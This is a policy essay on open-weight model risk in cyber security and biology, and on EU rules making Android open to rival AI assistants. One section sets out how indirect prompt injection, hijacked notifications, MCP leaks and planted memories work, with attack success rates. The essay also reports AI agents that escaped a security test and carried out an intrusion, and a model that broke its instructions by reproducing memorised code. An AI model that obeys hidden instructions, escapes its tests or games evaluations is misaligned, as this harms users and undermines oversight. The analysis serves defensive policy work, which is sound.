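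AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and taking programs apart. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest needed at least ten years' experience in the field. It also set them a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

On the short tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

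The network result is the weaker of the two, because AISI had only a few such networks, and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against a real company. AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models behind a large jump in ability that April.

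The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, was developed at Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the patch and a vulnerable version of the engine, and it earns partial credit for each stage it completes towards a full attack.

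The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same test on Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. Z.ai published its own score for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and KrASIA reported it.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
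| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |

Gaps of a few points mean little, because the testers used different set-ups and GLM-5.2 itself scored 24% in two other tests. But partial credit hides a larger difference in how often models achieved the most serious outcome, running whatever code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never did, whereas the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In July 2026, open models still seemed well short of Mythos Preview.

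GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap a month later. Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated its ability to build attacks at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai used the same base model for both versions, so the improvement came from further training. Others can also train published weights further, so a test on the day of release may understate what the model will eventually do.

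### GLM-5.3 compared with Mythos Preview

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, as Kumari reports. Chance could easily produce a difference of six even if the attempts were independent, and they weren't, because they targeted a small set of flaws.

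Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But it has no obvious commercial reason to report that a model anyone can download nearly equals Mythos Preview, which it had restricted. CAISI has no product to sell, and on 17 September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then, about four months behind the US frontier. The two findings are compatible, because Mythos Preview dates from April and a near tie with it in August also means a lag of about four months.

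The gap looked larger in tests of whole attacks. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra, a closed model from OpenAI, completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

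GLM-5.3 also got some of its answers from memory. In a flaw-finding test, Irregular told it not to reproduce code it remembered, but memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. High scores on known flaws may therefore overstate how well the model would find new ones. But in one of Anthropic's experiments, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack, working for about a day with less than an hour of attention from a researcher.

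### The first open model at a given level

In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program under attack in 4% of tasks, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. An attacker without access to the best closed models therefore had no equally good open alternative to GLM-5.3 when Z.ai published its weights at the end of August.

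A second open model of the same strength would have added much less. Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). If that model is as good at building attacks as GLM-5.3, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed attackers waiting for an open model by about ten weeks.

Even a closed model may have substitutes. In June 2026, security leaders organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, wrote to the US government that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But an attacker using GPT-5.5 has to get past OpenAI's monitoring, so the model is only a partial substitute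 for weights on the attacker's own machine.

Developers also can't treat the lag of four to seven months as fixed, because it depended on when other developers chose to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to that excuse applies here too. But the leading open models in these tests came from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies, so a rule covering only American or European developers would not have stopped their release.

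Measuring each release against the last one can also hide a large cumulative effect. Suppose every new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the best existing one does. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but after ten releases attackers are 63% more effective. Comparing a release with existing models is the right way to judge that release, but governments should also track the cumulative effect.

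### What defenders gained

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, closed models refused to process the attack commands from the July 2026 intrusion, so Hugging Face's investigators finished their analysis with GLM-5.2, whose weights are published. OpenAI later concluded that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had escaped from a security test. Keeping a model's weights private had therefore not prevented the attack.

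A closed lab could solve refusals by approving trusted investigators. But it would have to approve them before an attack, and many organisations don't know they will need approval until somebody has broken in. A model running on the organisation's own machines also sends no data to an outside company, which matters when the data are records of a break-in.

Access to a closed model can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its user. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company complied by disabling both for every customer, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, gives this kind of dependence as a reason for India to rely on open models instead.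 A hospital or power company can keep using an open model it has already downloaded, whatever the US government decides.

Open models can help with prevention as well as investigation. In one paper that the Indian article cites, a coordinated group of open models found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its own model, GLM-5.3, found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

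The open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. At those prices, $10,000 pays for about 660 tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 1,600 with GLM-5.2. The lower price helps a volunteer project with little money, but it also helps a criminal gang, and cheaper searching doesn't help the volunteers write or test the patches.

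Large models are also expensive to run privately. Tom's Hardware reports that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. This may keep casual attackers from using it for a while, but it also excludes small defenders who can't send their data to a hosting company. Smaller versions lower this barrier for both groups. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash needed eight hours and $20.40 of computing to build its attack on Chrome, with 20 minutes of human attention.

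Z.ai gave selected security partners access about two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote a researcher who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. But two weeks is short, and with the baseline rates in Commey's model, defenders finish in time in only about 9% of cases. A better argument that defenders had time is that some had been using Mythos Preview since April, and Anthropic says its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

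Published weights can't be recalled, and people who download them can remove their safeguards.

### Flaws disclosed and harm done

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought this would have led to more security incidents, but would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden leap in risk. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview, and more than a month after its weights became public, he saw little evidence that much had changed.

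One week in October 2026 had so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab and one known as PHP2Shell, that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software.

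His original argument had a weakness even before October. GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in that time defenders had found and fixed many of the flaws that such a model could find. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in Firefox. If the weights had been public in April, attackers could have searched the same code before those fixes existed. The calm in September, after defenders had this head start, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a release without one.

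A month is also a short time to look for harm. Attackers need time to learn how to use a model, choose targets and break in, and victims may not notice for months. But Lambert was right that some people had made testable predictions of disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. So far, nothing in the public record from that autumn fits that description.

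The October wave does not settle the question either, because it was a wave of disclosures, and defenders may have found those flaws before any attacker did. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders find 100 in a normal year but 400 with better tools. Disclosures quadruple, but the number of undisclosed flaws left for attackers to find falls from 900 to 600. The program is safer in the long run, but only if its users install the 400 fixes before attackers learn from them.

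By mid-November, the US government knew of attacks on only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year, although one widely exploited flaw can do more damage than thousands of unused ones. Lambert took the strain on the emergency teams that respond to intrusions as a sign that the system was working, but that strain is harmful even if the teams stop every attack.

In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert pointed out that the industry had a long history of such thefts, so little can be concluded about AI from this case without evidence of how the attackers got in. To blame open weights, an investigator would have to show that the attackers used them and that a closed model or an older tool wouldn't have worked.

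Joshua Saxe, a cyber-security researcher, made a stronger case for wide access on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the October wave. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he pointed out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He thought defenders had more to gain from AI, and more reason to adopt it quickly, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. He also noted that AI for writing deceptive messages had been widely available for years without completely transforming attackers' methods.

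These are good reasons to expect a large total benefit for defenders, but each organisation defends itself separately. A bank's graphics processors don't protect a village clinic, and the clinic may be the easier target. If skilled attackers can already break into almost any system, much of AI's benefit to attackers may come from helping less skilled ones and letting skilled ones attack more victims at once. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes exposed administrator pages, missing second login checks and outdated software. Organisations can find most of these problems without a frontier model, so the obstacle is often a lack of time, money or someone responsible for the repair.

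Saxe wants frontier closed models to be widely available to defenders, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and he expects the monitoring to deter serious attackers. This gives defenders most of the benefit without giving attackers an unmonitored copy. He also favours stronger American open models, but mainly because he fears that democracies will otherwise run their computer systems on models under China's indirect control. He accepts that releasing such models could help attackers but thinks Chinese control is the greater danger. That may be a good reason to publish the weights, but it is not evidence that open weights favour defence.

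### Why biology is different

A biological attack targets human bodies, which nobody can patch the way they patch software. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Britain didn't authorise the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until that December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between. A year later, more than 40% of the world's people still hadn't had a dose.

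AI could shorten the design stage further, but in 2020 that would have saved only days. Researchers still have to check that a vaccine is safe in people, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to persuade people to accept them. For some diseases, including HIV, decades of research have produced no vaccine. International health bodies hope to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. If cases doubled every week, one infection would grow to about 20,000 in that time.

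Some defences work before anyone knows what the disease is. Better ventilation slows the spread of many airborne infections, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. Neither requires everyone to have a frontier model's weights, though researchers may use AI to improve both.

Biology also has fewer defenders than cyber security, and they are easier to identify. Millions of organisations run software that they need to protect, and no AI lab could vet them all. In biology, a lab can give many of the groups that develop vaccines and treatments access to a model without publishing its weights. Restricting access therefore hinders defenders less than it does in cyber security, though it could still exclude good researchers in poorer countries.

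### A trial with novices

Laboratory work takes practical skill, so an AI model's correct answers to biology questions may not be enough to help an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

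In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or about four people against five. Taken at face value, AI didn't help novices finish the process. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A combined analysis of the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

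Only about nine people finished, so the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect on completion. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may have the practical skill but lack a particular piece of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe would place some of them in the "Goldilocks zone", where a release helps most.

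The trial is the best evidence that AI gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, but it also predates the open models that people can now use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, which was itself several months newer than the models in the trial.

CAISI's own evidence on biology is about whether models refuse to answer sensitive questions. In its tests, GLM-5.2 answered these questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

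OpenAI tried to measure ability more directly before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cyber security. The resulting model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models, but not enough to advance the frontier substantially. This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, since it compares a release with its substitutes. But the estimate came from the company that wanted to release the model, and it relied on written tests rather than laboratory work.

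### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If biological weaknesses can't be fixed quickly, developers can try to keep some of the knowledge an attacker needs out of their open models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data before they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about such material and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of one). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed much sooner.

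A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied alongside the question, for example through a search tool. The filtered models were far smaller than GLM-5.3, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Filtering may be weaker still in models that work with genetic sequences. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, which restored some of the missing ability. The sequences needed were few and public, so leaving them out had created only a modest obstacle.

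Filtering is even less promising for cyber security, because the same knowledge lets a model write good code and find flaws in it. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged as the company expanded the model's general training, although Axios reports that it also let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. A developer could leave out that practice, but removing everything useful to a hacker would make the model bad at writing code.

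### The two fields side by side

| Condition | Cyber security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get it anyway | Usually within months, if others keep publishing; least true of the first open model at its level | Partly, since much is public, but there is little evidence on what current models add |
| Defenders can use it | Yes, if they have the staff and computing power | Yes, but many could use it through vetted access |
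| A fix exists | For most software flaws | For some diseases |
| The fix arrives first | For products that update within days | Rarely |
| A mistake is reversible or limited | Not reversible; the harm is often limited, but not if attackers reach critical systems | Not reversible; the worst harm could be enormous |

In cyber security, the case for publishing a model's weights is good if the model only matches existing open ones, because attackers gain little and defenders who can't rely on a hosted service gain something useful. The case is weaker for a model like GLM-5.3, the first open model of its strength, unless defenders have already had months to use an equally good one. Epoch's experiment showed that Firefox users were exposed even after defenders had that head start, and users of products that are slower to deliver fixes are worse off.

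In biology, the conditions about fixes are mostly unmet, so the case for publishing weights depends almost entirely on whether attackers would gain much from them. The novice trial is somewhat reassuring about mid-2025 models, but a developer releasing a stronger model would need new evidence, including tests with people who already have laboratory skills.

But a general-purpose model comes as one set of weights, so a developer can't release its ability to find software flaws without also releasing its knowledge of biology. Even a strong case for helping cyber defenders therefore doesn't justify releasing a model that also gives substantial help with biological weapons. Filtering the training data could separate these abilities, if it works in models as large as the ones defenders want.

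## Requiring AI services to interoperate

A company can let outsiders use its AI model, or connect their own products to it, while the weights stay on its own computers, so it can still cut off anyone who misuses the access. People who want AI services to interoperate are asking for one or more of four things:

- A rival assistant gets the same access to a phone's functions as the assistant of the company that controls the phone's software.
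- Users can move their history, and what an assistant remembers about them, to a competitor.
- Assistants and tools from different companies connect through common protocols.
- A company that sells access to a model treats competing applications the same as its own.

Only the first has so far led to a detailed order from a regulator.

### What Europe ordered Google to open

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services, and it issued binding measures on 16 July. The Commission acted under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, which also covers rival browser engines' access to the iPhone. Google's assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps and respond to a spoken phrase while the screen is off, but assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. Bruegel (2026) had argued for regulation because ordinary antitrust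 cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

The measures cover 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. With the user's consent, a rival assistant could draft and send an email, or read a shopping list and order each item from a supermarket's app. It would do the shopping in a separate virtual window, imitating a person's taps, while the user did something else. Google has to provide all this for free, but doesn't have to publish Gemini's weights.

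Google may demand certification for five of the features.

| Google may require certification | Open to any app, with the user's consent |
|---|---|
| Operating other apps by imitating the user | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors |
| Carrying out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Listening for a wake word |
| Searching data that apps store on the phone | Opening when the user holds down the home button |
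| Making unprompted suggestions from the user's context | Using AI models already on the phone |
| Changing settings and controlling media | Installing other AI models |
| | Running in the background |

To be certified, an assistant must ask again before it does anything sensitive or irreversible, limit accidental data disclosure, meet basic app security standards and resist attacks that would override the user's wishes. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the same conditions apply to Gemini, whereas Apple's conditions for rival browser engines don't apply to its own.

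Google can certify assistants itself, but it must also approve independent certifiers and accept their decisions. It can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm. Published accounts differ on who can permanently revoke a certification. The Hacker News says Google can withdraw only its approval of the certifier, whereas Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) says Google can revoke any certification.

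### Google's objections

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* says that phone makers now vet deeply integrated assistants and that the decision removes this safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, make the case in detail in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They object most strongly to two parts of the measures.

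One loophole is that any app can ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. Users can also waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone, and Google is not allowed to hide this option in the developer settings. Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes a gift to scammers, who already talk frightened people into handing over access to their phones.

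The second objection is especially strong because the people who most need the protection are the most likely to waive it under pressure. The accompanying statistics are less useful. For example, Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion in annual losses to scams, but that figure covers all scams and doesn't measure how many more would result from opening these features. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed the post work for testing and certification companies, which could gain business from stricter certification, though that doesn't make them wrong.

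### Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

Kleidermacher and Liderman also warn about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other outside content that an assistant will read. A language model receives both the user's request and the outside content as text, so it can follow instructions in the content as if they came from the user. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails and one contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger, the assistant might forward them.

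Gemini has had this problem too. The Hacker News reports that SafeBreach, a security company, hijacked one of Gemini's Android agents through the text of a notification, without any malicious app on the phone. Google blocked the attack in November 2025. The measures would also let rival assistants read notifications.

Published success rates for attacks vary widely with the test. In AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, hidden instructions took over the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate program screened for attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic tested an assistant that operates a web browser and reported that its safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test. In a public competition in spring 2025, people made about 1.8 million attempts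 against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and every agent failed at least some of the time.

These figures are at least a year old and newer models may do better, but even a 1% success rate is a problem when attacks cost almost nothing. At that rate, an attacker who exposed a million assistants to one hostile message could expect to hijack 10,000 of them. Published rates can also make a defence look stronger than it is if nobody has tried hard to beat it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

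Asking users to confirm important actions helps only if they check the requests carefully. Suppose hidden instructions lead an assistant to propose a harmful payment in 5% of attacks. If users approve 20% of those payments, 1% of attacks succeed. If they have clicked through so many requests that they approve 80%, 4% of attacks succeed.

### Does the mandate make phones less secure?

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argues that it does. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, published the paper on 9 April, before the Commission had released a draft of the measures.

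They mainly argue that the Digital Markets Act contradicts another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which they read as requiring that software have only the access it needs ("least privilege"). For the certified features, the contradiction is smaller than they suggest. An assistant can't order groceries without operating the supermarket's app, so giving it that access is consistent with least privilege.

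They have a better case on the open features. The Hacker News reports that Google is not allowed to restrict these by type of app or by purpose, so a torch app could ask for continuous microphone access it doesn't need. Data protection law would still apply, but on the phone itself, the main obstacle would be the user's refusal. This weakness can be corrected, because Google can ask the Commission to move sensor data to the certified group if it shows good cause.

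Năsulea and Năsulea also point to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of Windows computers. That software ran in the Windows kernel. None of the 11 features gives a rival access to Android's kernel, and Google can still isolate apps from one another, so the comparison exaggerates the danger.

Their comparison with Cambridge Analytica is more apt. A certified assistant will be able to read a user's text messages, and the people who sent them will have no say. Gemini's access already raises the same problem, but each additional assistant sends those messages to another company.

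The paper proposes giving every app basic access and reserving deep access for certified services. The Commission's April draft had no certification scheme for AI assistants, but the July measures include one. Năsulea and Năsulea also wanted users to decide which services get deep access, and the option to waive certification goes further towards user choice than Google thinks safe.

The effect on a particular phone also depends on what its owner would use otherwise. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of hijacking Gemini in a year and a 1% chance of hijacking a rival. Switching to the rival halves the risk, but running both raises it to about 3%. So even a safer rival adds risk if people install it alongside Gemini. The measures will require Android to let several assistants listen at once from August 2028.

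Nobody can measure the effect yet, because Google has until 1 February 2027 to publish draft certification terms and until 1 August to open most of the features. Wolters Kluwer points out that conditions such as being "adequately hardened" against attack give the Commission nothing definite to test. Google could exploit that vagueness to exclude a safe competitor, and a certifier could approve an unsafe one.

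On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under appeal in early December. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google also asked for interim relief, but apparently only from a companion decision that makes it share search data with rivals. The law firm notes that Google couldn't recall shared data if it later won. Google could close an Android interface again, but rivals would keep whatever they had already copied.

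Apple has kept its new AI version of Siri out of the EU. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple says EU law would force it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a phone, and that regulators rejected safer designs. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met European standards and asked for a blanket exemption. Whichever account is right, a mandate can leave users with fewer assistants if a company withholds a feature rather than share it.

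### A common protocol for tools

Assistants also need to reach services beyond the phone, such as a company's files or a booking system. If each of 10 assistants needed a separate connection to each of 100 services, programmers would have to build 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, they would adapt each assistant and each service only once, making 110 adaptations.

Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It lets an assistant use another company's tool without either company needing the other's code or weights. The tool's owner runs a program called a server, which sends the assistant a list of the tool's functions, with a description of each and the information it needs. The model chooses a function from the list, the assistant sends the request to the server, and the answer is added to the text the model works from.

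OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Google had also published Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. No government required any of this, so there is little reason to mandate the protocols themselves.

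A mandate would make more difference where a powerful service refuses to deal with other companies' agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity said the agent acted for customers with their permission, while Amazon said outside agents must identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to exclude them. A common protocol lets an agent send Amazon a request but does not determine whether Amazon must accept it.

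MCP also makes hidden instructions more dangerous by making tools easier to combine. Its specification says that users should approve what tools do, but that the protocol can't enforce this. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that text planted in a public software project could lead an agent to disclose code from its user's private projects. The connection had worked as intended, but the agent had access to both the public and private projects.

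A stranger's text could extract private data through an AI assistant that can read outside content, read private data and send information out. If the assistant has three tools for the first, four for the second and two for the third, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes for this theft. An email account can be used for all three, so adding one raises the number to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. Testing each tool separately would miss most of this risk.

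Meta proposed in 2025 that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three similar abilities. The Android measures make it harder for Google to impose such a limit only on rivals, because it has to apply its security conditions to Gemini too. This is fair to competitors, and it may also improve security if it leads Google to restrict Gemini.

### Moving an assistant's memory

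Portability could do more for users of an AI assistant than for members of a social network, because most people use an assistant alone. They stay with an assistant because it has learned how they like to work, what medicines they take and what their current projects are, and they would have to explain all this again if they switched.

European data protection law already lets people take the data they have provided to a service, but regulators interpret this right as excluding conclusions the service has drawn from that data. A user may therefore get a file of old conversations without the profile the assistant built from them. The Digital Markets Act has stronger portability rules, but they apply only to designated services, and Macfarlanes notes that the Act doesn't expressly list AI assistants as a category.

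Some companies voluntarily offer limited portability. Since 2025, Anthropic has let people paste in a summary of what another chatbot remembers about them. This works for a few pages of preferences, but the copy soon goes out of date if someone keeps using both assistants.

Several developers have proposed storing the memory outside the assistant and connecting to it through MCP. Anthropic included a simple memory server among its early examples, and in May 2025 the start-up Mem0 released OpenMemory, which stores memories on the user's own computer. Each assistant can look up what it needs and add what it learns, so a user who changes assistants only has to connect the new one.

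MCP provides the connection but not a common format for memories. Some systems store plain sentences, while others store lists of numbers that are useful only with the model that made them. A company could also let its assistant read the shared memory without adding what the assistant learns. To prevent this, a mandate would have to cover writing to the shared memory as well as reading from it, and require a form that other assistants can use.

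A shared memory can also spread an attack from one assistant to another. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant a lasting false memory in ChatGPT, which then influenced later conversations. If the user moved that memory to another assistant, the attacker's instruction would go with it. Services could reduce this risk by showing users what they are importing, recording where each memory came from, and never treating memories as commands.

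The user should also be able to share only part of the memory. A travel assistant may need to know about a wheelchair but not about a divorce. Without such limits, a service that makes switching easier would also give every new assistant years of private information from the start.

### Equal access to a model

Net neutrality requires internet providers to treat websites equally. "AI neutrality" applies the same idea to companies that sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell software companies access to their models and also make applications that compete with those customers. A neutrality rule would require them to offer competitors the same models, at the same speed and on the same terms, as their own applications get. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed non-discrimination rules of this kind in 2023, drawing on the law of railways and utilities.

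An AI developer can cut off companies that rely on its models. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of programming software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. Reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase never happened, but Windsurf's customers had already lost a service they relied on.

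But a supplier sometimes has to refuse a customer for safety reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. A rule requiring Anthropic to serve everyone equally would have protected the attackers' access too. It would also have stopped Anthropic from letting Mozilla and other defenders use Mythos Preview before the public could.

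American railways show one way to reconcile the two aims. They generally have to carry even highly poisonous chlorine if the shipper meets federal safety rules. Likewise, a neutrality law could let an AI company refuse a customer for breaching published safety conditions, but not for competing with it. The company would have to give its reasons, and the customer could appeal.

That distinction is sometimes hard to apply. A competitor may want access so that it can train its own model on the answers. This is a commercial threat, but it can also spread dangerous abilities to a model with weaker safeguards. A company might also claim that a capability is too dangerous to sell while offering it in its own application. This may be true, because the company may be able to monitor its own application more closely, but the company should have to explain why the two cases differ.

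Customers can also often switch to another model, whereas a rival assistant can't reach most Android users without Android. The case for a neutrality rule is therefore stronger when one company has a clear lead than when several sell comparable models. But the safety reasons for restricting access may also be strongest when one company has a clear lead.

### An assistant with its user's permissions

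Requiring access to a phone's functions closely resembles the browser-engine mandates, because the company that controls the phone has to open its interfaces to a competitor and the dispute is about who sets the security conditions. Requiring common protocols resembles requiring messaging services to interoperate, especially when agents from different companies exchange tasks and one company has to trust another's checks. Moving an assistant's memory is more like Utah's data-sharing law than either of these, and AI neutrality is closer to the rules for railways.

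Browsers and messaging apps also handle text from strangers, but a hostile web page generally needs a flaw in the browser to take over a computer, and a scam message has to deceive a person. Hostile text can manipulate an assistant that acts for its user without deceiving the user, and the assistant already has permission to read messages and make payments. Developers can block a particular attack, as Google did, but nobody has found a fix that reliably stops new ones. Switching off the interface after an attack doesn't recover stolen money or data.

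This hazard comes from what the assistant is allowed to do, so a regulator could grant access in stages. Rival assistants could at first only read and draft. They could send messages or make payments only after independent testers had measured how often hidden instructions hijack them. Gemini already has many of these abilities, so it would have to take the same test. Otherwise, the safety rule would also protect Google's lead.

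## Shared safety baselines for AI developers

A regulator can withhold an AI assistant's permission to make payments until the assistant passes a test, and can revoke it later. Tang's shared baseline would have to cover every developer, including those who publish their models' weights and cannot withdraw access afterwards.

Proposals for such a minimum mostly draw on the same few duties, and several of them mean much less for an open model.

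| Duty | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Possible | Possible, if testers also remove the safeguards |
| Make the model refuse dangerous requests | Works while the safeguards hold | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Watch for misuse and ban offenders | The developer can do it | Only hosting companies can, for their own customers |
| Protect the weights from thieves | Essential | Pointless after publication |
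| Report serious incidents | The developer often sees them | The developer may never hear of them |
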